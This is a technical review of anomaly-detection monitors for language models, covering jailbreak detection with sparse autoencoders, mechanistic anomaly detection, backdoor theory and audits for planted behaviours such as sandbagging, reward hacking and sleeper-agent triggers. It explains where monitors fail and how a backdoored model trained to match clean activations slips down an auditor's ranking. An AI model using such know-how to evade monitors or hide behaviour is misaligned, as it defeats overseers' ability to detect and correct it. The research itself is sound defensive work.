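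With both stages, the average success rate of 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 52% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 75% to 10% on Mistral. For most attacks, the system stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens. It took about 86 tokens to stop DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested stories. Liu and colleagues expect that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need new reference data.

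## Scoring activations with sparse autoencoders

Distance scores compare a new activation with the reference set as a whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks the activation down into features that recur across many texts, such as animals or the past tense. A monitor can then measure how many features are active, how rare they are, and how much of the activation they don't account for.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

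Researchers usually train an SAE on a language model's activations at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions multiplied by their strengths. Training minimises

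‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared error favours accurate reconstruction, while the penalty on total strength pushes most features to zero. An SAE normally has many more features than the activation has coordinates. Goodfire's SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for 4,096 coordinates. Encoding one token with it takes about 268 million multiplications, roughly 3% of the number used to run the model on that token.

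Suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Cheapest combination | Active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1.75 × (1, 0) + 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 3 × (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If activations like (3, 4) are common in the training data, a dedicated feature lowers the penalty, because the total strength is then 5 instead of 7. Rare activations don't get their own features, so the SAE builds them from several others, as with (4, 3), or leaves part of them out, as with (3, −1).

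An unfamiliar input may therefore need more features, have a larger reconstruction error, or both. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the number of active features grew as the input became less structured.

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that harder questions and longer contexts concentrate the final-layer activation in fewer coordinates. This need not contradict the point above, because an activation can become sparser in coordinates while needing more SAE features. They measured raw coordinates, and a feature's direction can span many of those. For example, the vector (5, 0) uses one coordinate, but an SAE whose only directions were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would need both features to rebuild it. The trend is also weaker in the middle layers and noisy for single inputs.

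### Adding up errors and rare features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs of unfamiliarity in one number. They call it an energy score, but it has no connection with logit energy:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

In the error term, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training set, so a typical training example gets a value of 1. In the feature term, pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. The logarithm is the feature's weight, which is 0 for a feature active in half of the examples, 2.20 at 10%, 4.60 at 1% and 6.91 at 0.1%. Features active in more than half of the examples have negative weights, so they lower the score. A feature that was never active in training would have an infinite weight, so pᵢ needs a minimum value.

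The weights have a probabilistic justification. If every feature were either on or off and independent of the others, the feature term would equal the surprisal of the whole pattern of active features, up to a constant. Real features vary in strength, and doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution, so this interpretation holds only loosely.

The following example uses invented numbers. The SAE has four features, and s = 2. The ordinary input is "The dog ran home" and the odd one is "The dgo rna hoem".

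| Term | Active in training | Weight | Ordinary: strength | Ordinary: contribution | Odd: strength | Odd: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 80% | −1.39 | 1.0 | −1.39 | 1.0 | −1.39 |
| Animals | 10% | 2.20 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Names of months | 1% | 4.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.68 |
| Sailing | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.07 |
| Error (1.8 and 5.0), divided by s | – | – | – | 0.90 | – | 2.50 |
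| Energy score | | | | 1.71 | | 7.96 |

Most of the increase comes from months and sailing, which have nothing to do with the sentence. Suresh and colleagues call such features spurious.

A simple count of active features is the same for every input in a top-k SAE, like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), because the encoder keeps a fixed number of features. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with the penalty on total strength.

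### Typos in children's stories

Large language models have seen so much text that it is hard to find inputs that are certainly unfamiliar to them. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot change how a word splits into tokens. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories. They then chose a share of the words and added one typo to each by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals.

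The number of different features active over a text rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the layer-6 SAE used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The energy score rose too:

| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scores higher than stories with half their words misspelled, so harmless but unfamiliar text can get a high score, as it can with other anomaly scores.

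It is also unclear which term makes up most of these scores. If the code follows the printed formula, the error term should be about 1 for typical training text, and the feature term contributes nearly all of the 527.9. If the code instead averaged s over coordinates but summed the numerator, the error term would be about 512, the model's width, and would make up most of the score. Anyone implementing this score should record the two terms separately.

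The scores for clean and misspelled text overlapped heavily when 20% of words had typos and were almost completely separate at 80%. The table compares AUROCs for telling clean stories from misspelled ones.

| Score | 20% of words | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE score beats Mahalanobis distance at both levels, but on one small model and one kind of change.

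The paper's appendix also tests alarm thresholds at the 80% level. Each threshold is a number of standard deviations above the mean score of normal text.

| Threshold above the mean | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.7% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

The false-alarm rates are close to those of a bell curve, so standard deviations work well as a scale here. However, these detection rates apply only to severely damaged text. At the 20% level, the AUROC is 0.815. If those scores also followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold of two standard deviations would catch only about 23% of the misspelled texts.

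The separation was also weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, which has probably seen many typos in training. Its mean score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words, but the two sets of scores overlapped more than they did for the small model.

Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. Its SAE feature count rose with the typo rate. A monitor for wrong answers could use this count only if the questions with the most extra features were the ones Llama gets wrong, and these results do not show that, because typos caused both changes.

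### Successful and failed jailbreaks

For their jailbreak experiment, Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the responses and judged that 4,571 prompts had succeeded and 5,367 had failed. The researchers encoded the layer-19 activation at the last token of each prompt, before Llama had written anything.

The researchers selected the 100 features whose activity correlated most with jailbreak success. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features and failed ones activated 5.3. The paper concludes that SAEs show that successful jailbreaks are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

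The experiment does not support that conclusion, because a monitor has to separate jailbreaks from ordinary traffic, and both groups in the experiment consist of jailbreaks. Several of the successful prompts printed in the paper are requests for fiction, such as a detective story or a school drama. Features for fiction could therefore correlate with success in this collection and be just as active when a novelist asks for help with a chapter.

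Choosing features by their correlation with success also guarantees a gap between the groups. Suppose none of the 65,536 features had a real link to success and each was active on 7.5% of prompts, about the average rate for the chosen 100. Picking the 100 features most correlated with success across 9,938 prompts would still give a gap of about 1.7 features by chance. The observed gap of 4.9 is larger, so some of the association is probably real. A fair estimate would require choosing the features on some prompts and counting how many are active on the rest.

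The selection also uses labels, so a detector based on these features would be a trained probe rather than an anomaly score. Counting all active features needs no labels, and the experimenters found a higher count for successful jailbreaks. But they reported no energy scores for jailbreaks, so the typo and jailbreak results concern different measures.

The closest thing to a detection test is in the appendix, where a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal cases, classified prompts by their number of extra features. It correctly labelled 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of failed ones, so its false-alarm rate is 32% if failed jailbreaks count as normal. But flagging a failed jailbreak may be welcome, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the detector would flag ordinary users' prompts.

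Suresh and colleagues had more success using the features to change the model. They fine-tuned Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. This shows that training towards the activations of refused prompts teaches the model to refuse, but not how well the original features would detect jailbreaks.

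### Harmful replies and unfamiliar harmless text

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with safe text in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They took activations at the last token of the model's reply, so their detectors run after the reply is complete. They fitted the scores to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks.

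The simpler method, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe examples by their SAE features and keeps only the features that are active most often across the whole safe set. It scores a new case by its total difference from the centre of the nearest group on those features. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features to keep for each group, adjusts the SAE slightly, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The table averages results over five models, each with at least eight billion parameters. The Gaussian mixture describes the safe activations as several overlapping bell-shaped groups and uses no SAE.

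| Method | Uses an SAE | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | Yes | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Yes | 0.909 | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | 0.903 | 61% |

LearnedMask-LoRA clearly beats Mahalanobis distance at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the Gaussian mixture does almost as well as LearnedMask-LoRA. On this evidence, modelling the safe data as several groups may matter more than using an SAE.

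As with distance scores, unfamiliar harmless text can score as abnormal. When Chen and colleagues added harmless data of two new kinds (everyday sentence completions and helpful-assistant conversations), the AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning that the new harmless cases often scored as more abnormal than the harmful ones.

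They then adjusted the scores separately for each group of examples, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data as labelled examples. This raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM to at least 0.96 on every model. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test cases, so the result does not show that the adjustment works for harmless text from other sources.

Some operators want the monitor to flag unfamiliar text even when it is harmless. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) introduces a score for requests outside an assistant's intended subject. The method removes very common features, keeps the ten strongest of the rest at each layer, and counts how often each feature follows another from layer to layer in normal text. A new request gets a high score if its transitions are rare. In a simplified version, checking pairs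 of features in consecutive layers gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking features one layer at a time. The method performed poorly with the smaller of the two models tested on CLINC150, a collection of 150 narrow request types, because many of these requests activate the same features. It also needs an SAE at every layer it uses.

### Two correlations with Mahalanobis distance

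There is little reason to train an SAE for a score that ranks inputs much as Mahalanobis distance does. Published results seem to conflict on how closely SAE scores track Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues report an absolute correlation below 0.09 between their energy score and Mahalanobis distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, reports a correlation of 0.99 between an SAE count and Mahalanobis distance.

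Suresh and colleagues correlated the scores of individual texts, while Johnston and colleagues correlated the AUROCs of whole detectors, with one point for each combination of dataset and layer. The second correlation shows that the two methods succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they may still flag different inputs.

For example, suppose detectors A and B each score three normal and three abnormal inputs from two datasets.

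| Dataset | Detector | Normal inputs | Abnormal inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| Hard | B | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Easy | A | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1 |
| Easy | B | 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 | 1 |

The two detectors have the same AUROC on each dataset, so the correlation between their AUROCs is 1. The correlation between their individual scores, however, is −1 on the hard dataset. It is 0.95 on the easy dataset because both detectors give much higher scores to the abnormal group there.

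The typo experiment shows a similar change. The correlation below 0.09 applies only when 20% of words have typos. The value for Mahalanobis distance is −0.07 at that rate and 0.66 when 80% of words have typos. When typos are this frequent, both scores rise on the misspelled texts, so they correlate even if they rank the texts within each group differently.

The SAE measures also differ. Johnston and colleagues used top-k SAEs and counted the features that were active on a test case but never on the trusted data. The energy score weights every active feature by strength and rarity, including those seen in the trusted data, then adds the reconstruction error.

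Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Their correlation supports the idea that these detectors work on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same individual inputs. An operator whose Mahalanobis monitor fails on a task therefore has little reason to expect their SAE count to work there. Combining the two scores might still help where both work moderately well. If the typo correlations cover equal numbers of clean and misspelled texts, and the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.4 within each group. Standardising and adding them would then raise the AUROC at 20% typos from 0.815 to about 0.93, which would be easy to test.

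## Testing whether a score catches changed behaviour

The experiments so far mostly measured whether a score separates unusual inputs, jailbreaks or wrong answers from normal cases. An operator may also want to detect when a model handles an ordinary request differently from usual. One cause is a backdoor, a change to the model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger. The text may look normal, so a score can catch this only if it depends on how the model reaches its output.

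### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model contains but its outputs don't show. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras will record in a vault that holds a diamond. The model may predict the same pictures of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

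The builder starts with trusted cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, and works out how the model's weights produce the predicted pictures. When the model predicts the same pictures for a new case, the builder checks whether the same explanation accounts for them. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm, so the builder doesn't have to list the ways of stealing a diamond in advance.

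The argument for the method is that a theft must break the normal explanation somewhere. Normally the camera picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. Tampering with the cameras breaks the link between the light and the picture, while swapping in a fake breaks the link between the atoms at one moment and the atoms at the next. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, and a swap is a very large disturbance.

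Detecting changed behaviour is different from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or an unusual one normally. If a model translates a line of Old Prussian the same way it translates Latin, an ideal detector would not flag the line, but a distance score might.

Christiano also sketches how to turn explanations into an alarm. Suppose that in the trusted data the diamond appears on camera for three reasons, which account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of cases. The builder doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that bad ones cause at most 0.5% of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could then be all the good ones. The set of all three reasons qualifies, and so does the set of the first two. The score for a new case is the smallest share of the effect that any qualifying set explains. A case with the second reason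 passes because both sets explain it. A case with the third reason triggers an alarm, and so does one with a reason that never occurred in the trusted data.

The rare third reason may be harmless, so the method can raise false alarms on familiar cases. Unfamiliar harmless cases are a bigger problem. If the trusted data contains no robbery attempts, a model that foils one keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the monitor may treat the defence like tampering. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and finding the earliest point where the causes of both readings meet. They meet at "the diamond is safe" whether or not the model had to foil a robbery, but not if a thief tampers with each sensor separately. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

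Christiano hopes that a deceptive model, which behaves well in training and betrays its operators later, will use different mechanisms at the two times. But a model that schemed from the start may have given honest answers because they served its goals, and may later lie for the same reason. Whether the lie counts as abnormal then depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons, and no existing algorithm settles that. ARC has since worked on much simpler systems. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its research, describes theoretical work on small networks with random weights.

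### What theory allows

Backdoors offer a simpler version of the problem, because the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the abnormal mechanism. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied them as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
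3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could then only guess.

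A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and takes their majority answer on the given input. The samples will probably not include the trigger, so the majority answer should match the clean function's, and a different answer from the suspect function reveals the backdoor.

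Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer to a single input and scramble the program so thoroughly that no detector with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that trained networks are already hard to read, so a weaker kind of scrambling could arise without an attacker. ARC sees some hope in records of the training process, which might help a defender in the way the attacker's secret key would, by making the trigger easy to find.

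A low-compute check does work for decision trees, which test one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf with the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth d receives 1/2^d of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree. The two trees then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those a + b tests, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees may disagree on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion), a + b must be at least 40.

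Suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The trigger is a random input for the clean tree, so its leaf there is almost certainly shallower than 20, and its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be deeper than 20. Flagging every input that reaches depth 20 or more therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% and misses at most 0.1% of triggers. This test needs one evaluation of the tree and no examples of triggers, so it is the closest equivalent in this theory to a single-pass anomaly score.

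The tree check works because the trigger leaves a visible trace, an unusually deep leaf. An example that Thomas Read found shows that a trace can be harder to see. Take the formula "x₃ and x₄", and compare it with

((x₁ or x₄x₂) x₂ or x₄x₃) x₃

where writing two terms together means "and". The two formulas disagree only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The same pattern extends to any number of inputs, and with 21 inputs the trigger is one input in 2.1 million. Yet every gate in the longer formula receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that checks the gates one by one finds nothing unusual on the trigger.

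But the trace remains. When the last input is 0, the running result near the end of the formula can be 1 only if all the earlier inputs are 1. That combination of 0 and 1 is extremely rare, although each value is common on its own. A monitor that compares distant parts of the formula could detect it, just as Mahalanobis distance detects unusual combinations of ordinary coordinates. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. The example therefore rules out simple local checks, while the cryptographic result rules out any efficient method that works in every case.

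Neither result shows how well a detector will work on a real language model. The analogy with deception is also weak, because a deceptive model would recognise its opportunity through its own reasoning instead of responding to a random trigger. New models trained in the same way might also become deceptive, which would make the voting defence useless.

### EleutherAI's faulty rules

Christiano's proposal needs explanations that nobody can yet compute for a large language model, so experimenters test ordinary anomaly scores instead. Johnston and colleagues state the underlying assumption that when a model behaves abnormally, its internal values should be statistical outliers compared with those from normal behaviour.

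One test used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions in two ways. If the prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice, the model was to answer correctly. If it contained one of 16 names like Bob, the model was to follow a faulty rule that often still gives the right answer. For example, a faulty rule for addition might check only the last digit, so it would accept both 17 + 25 = 42 and 17 + 25 = 62 but reject 17 + 25 = 43.

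The reference set contained only correct-rule cases from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set used the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind, and cases with Bob-like names counted as abnormal. Both normal and abnormal test cases had hard questions and names that were new to the detector, so it could not separate them by difficulty or novelty alone.

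The experimenters tried many signals besides activations. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if the output of one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) were replaced, for example by its average. Probe shift makes a similar estimate for a probe that predicts the model's answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over tasks.

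| Signal and score | What it needs besides a forward pass | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | – | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | – | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | The autoencoder | – | 0.737 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | A backward pass | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | A backward pass and a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |
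| Probe for common misconceptions | Labelled true and false statements | 0.642 | – |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | Extra runs | 0.506 | – |
| Activations, quantum entropy | A batch of unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The backward pass added almost nothing on average, but it helped on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI). For NLI on Mistral, the same score reached 0.957 when applied to attribution patching and 0.513 when applied to activations. The two kinds of signal thus fail on partly different tasks, but simply combining them did not improve the averages.

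Only the first two rows are plain single-pass anomaly scores, and their averages are well above chance. An earlier research update from EleutherAI gives a higher figure for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, 0.871, and the same figure for local outlier factor. Either way, results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show.

### Where detection fails on Llama

The next table shows the Llama results by task. The third column is an average over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried. Population questions are about whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, Sentiment questions are about the feeling a text expresses, Hemisphere questions are about where a city lies, and SciQ questions are about science.

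| Task | Llama learned the faulty rule | All detectors | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.890 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | Yes | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Population | Yes | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.528 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
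| NLI | No | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| SciQ | No | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.572 |

On arithmetic, the detectors average about 0.9, and the two simple scores are often perfect. On everything else, they are close to guessing.

We can learn little about the detectors from the failures on NLI, Hemisphere and SciQ, because Llama did not learn to behave differently on those tasks. (One passage of the paper leaves NLI out of this list.) Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the published averages of 0.741 and 0.762 match the averages over all ten tasks. Without these three tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and local outlier factor 0.843. These higher averages depend heavily on arithmetic, which makes up five of the seven remaining tasks.

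The failures on Population and Sentiment matter more, because Llama did learn both faulty rules. In Population, the correct answer to questions with Alice-like names was "yes" for all the easy ones and "no" for all the hard ones. Even normal test cases therefore differed from the reference set in their answers, which could hide a smaller difference between the two rules. SciQ had almost the same imbalance. But this shift alone cannot explain why local outlier factor got only 0.581 on Population with Llama, because it reached 0.987 with Mistral under the same shift.

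Sentiment is a clearer example of the scores failing because it has no such extreme shift. Llama's behaviour changed strongly with the name, yet both simple scores did no better than chance. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest why. In a middle layer, the activations for Sentiment separated true answers from false ones, but not correct-rule cases from faulty-rule cases. For Population, the main direction of variation in the same layer clearly separated the two rules.

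The missing information may still be present in directions that vary less. Quantum entropy uses a batch of unlabelled test cases to find directions in which they vary more than the reference set, then gives those directions extra weight. A score that uses only the reference set cannot identify which directions will matter. Quantum entropy reached 0.975 on Sentiment for Mistral and 0.789 for Llama.

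A clear change in one direction can be nearly invisible to a score that treats all directions alike. As a rough example, suppose activations vary independently along 400 directions, and the faulty rule shifts one of them by three standard deviations. A detector that measured only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 400 directions, which gives about 400 for a normal case and 409 for an abnormal one. Normal cases vary around their average by about 28, so the extra 9 is hard to detect, and the AUROC is only 0.59.

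The results for both models fit this explanation. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres of the two groups by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A builder cannot compute the ratio for a new failure, because that requires examples of the failure.

Detection was also generally worse on Llama than on Mistral, although Llama is the more capable model. Local outlier factor averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.80 on Llama across the five tasks that allow a direct comparison between models that had learned the faulty rule: addition, subtraction, multiplication, Population and Sentiment. Most of the gap comes from the last two. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but an operator shouldn't assume that a detector validated on one model will work on another.

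### Detecting the name instead of the behaviour

The successes also need checking, because a detector can separate the two groups without detecting a faulty rule. EleutherAI's first version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising one word. The average AUROC was 0.95, but the same method did significantly worse when the researchers used many names. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, and detection was worse or no better with the extra names on every task except modular addition.

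Using many names reduces this problem but does not remove it. The detector had not seen the test names, but fine-tuning had already taught the model which names belonged together. The model could represent "a name from the second group" in its activations, and the detector could detect that representation regardless of how the model then behaved.

Modular addition on Mistral happens to test this possibility. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks where the model did not learn the faulty rule, yet local outlier factor separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.999. A large change in behaviour can't explain that score, because there wasn't one. The detector was probably detecting the group of names, or some preparation for a rule that the model never fully learned.

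On Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 when both rules gave the same answer and 0.807 when they gave different answers, so the detector doesn't depend on wrong answers. Christiano's proposal requires this, because a right answer given for the wrong reason should also be flagged. But a detector that only recognised names would show the same pattern.

### Comparing two models offline

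Later work on hidden behaviour has often used more than an anomaly score from one forward pass. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes several examples. One scanner recovers backdoor triggers from poisoned training examples that a model has memorised. A test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation) adds noise to the model to see whether its performance improves. TRACE looks for reward hacking by measuring how little of its written reasoning a model needs to obtain the reward. Other detectors use trained probes, such as those Anthropic used to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

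Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, needs no examples of the behaviour. It starts with a suspect model and a second model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures where they still differ:

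s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(x), h′(x))]

Here h and h′ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at the last token of the prompt, the cosine measures how closely their directions agree, and the sum runs over the layers. The procedure resembles the voting defence in the backdoor game, but it trains one copy on activations instead of several copies on answers.

The comparison also addresses a weakness of distance scores, which can be high only because a prompt's language or subject is rare. A rare language or subject moves the activations of both models, so much of its effect should cancel. In the test on one backdoored model, the scores for 518 varied groups of prompts formed a narrow bell curve, and prompts close to the trigger stood out from it.

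The table gives the average score for prompts with the trigger and for near misses, which resemble those prompts but should not activate the behaviour. Scores are in standard deviations of the scores on ordinary prompts, and 1.645 marks the start of the top 5% of a bell curve.

| Suspect model and hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
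| Qwen2.5, slants policy advice for users who claim to be federal staff | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent, prints a hateful phrase after a code word | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Gemma 2, sandbags on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| OLMo 3, hacks the grading of coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible political censorship | 0.85 | −0.27 |

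The method gave strong signals for the planted behaviours and a modest one at best for censorship. The reward hacking result is less certain than it looks, because OLMo's extra training had concentrated almost entirely on prompts about grading. The score may reflect that training in general rather than the hacking.

Near misses exceeded 1.645 on eight of the twelve models tested. This helps an auditor, who can learn from high-scoring prompts about Harry Potter what the trigger concerns, even if nobody has guessed it. But a monitor that scores live traffic would raise false alarms on harmless prompts about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the ranking for a person who inspects the model by hand.

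The method also needs much more than a single forward pass. Each audit requires fine-tuning a full model and running both models on every scored prompt. It requires a clean model to start from. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters. The method would miss triggers with no meaningful neighbours, such as a random password, unless the auditor happened to include them.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model with the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the mildest setting of one variant, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st among the 518 groups, with a score of 1.64. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time if an auditor is less likely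 to find it.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of behaviour detection should use the same kind of input in both conditions. The simplest way is to ask every question twice, once with a normal cue and once with the trigger, and to balance the correct answers between the reference and test sets. Both cues should be new to the detector, as the test names were in the EleutherAI study. Otherwise a score may be high only because one of the cues was unfamiliar.

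A control model can show how much of the detection comes from the cue. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on a model that follows a faulty rule for Bob-like names. The experimenter fine-tunes a second copy on the same names, but teaches it to always answer correctly and to write its answers to Bob-like names in capitals. This copy still has to recognise Bob-like names, but it has no faulty rule. If the detector's AUROC on this copy is 0.93, the detector is mostly picking up the names. If the AUROC is 0.55, the faulty rule more likely explains the original 0.95.

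The experimenter also has to confirm that behaviour changed. Johnston and colleagues asked each question with both kinds of name and compared the probabilities of the answers that the two rules would give. If the name makes no difference, the case doesn't belong in an average of detection results but is valuable as a control. Reporting results separately for cases where the rules agree and cases where they disagree shows whether a detector is merely flagging wrong answers.

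Testers must choose all of the detector's settings before they see the triggers, including the layer, the number of directions, and whether high or low scores are suspicious. For Population on Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 at layer 10 but 0.49 when the scores from all layers were combined. Someone who picked layer 10 after seeing the results would report weak detection where an operator without labels would have had none. The test should also include different kinds of triggers, because a detector that finds code words may miss a trigger that depends on the user's tone or profession.

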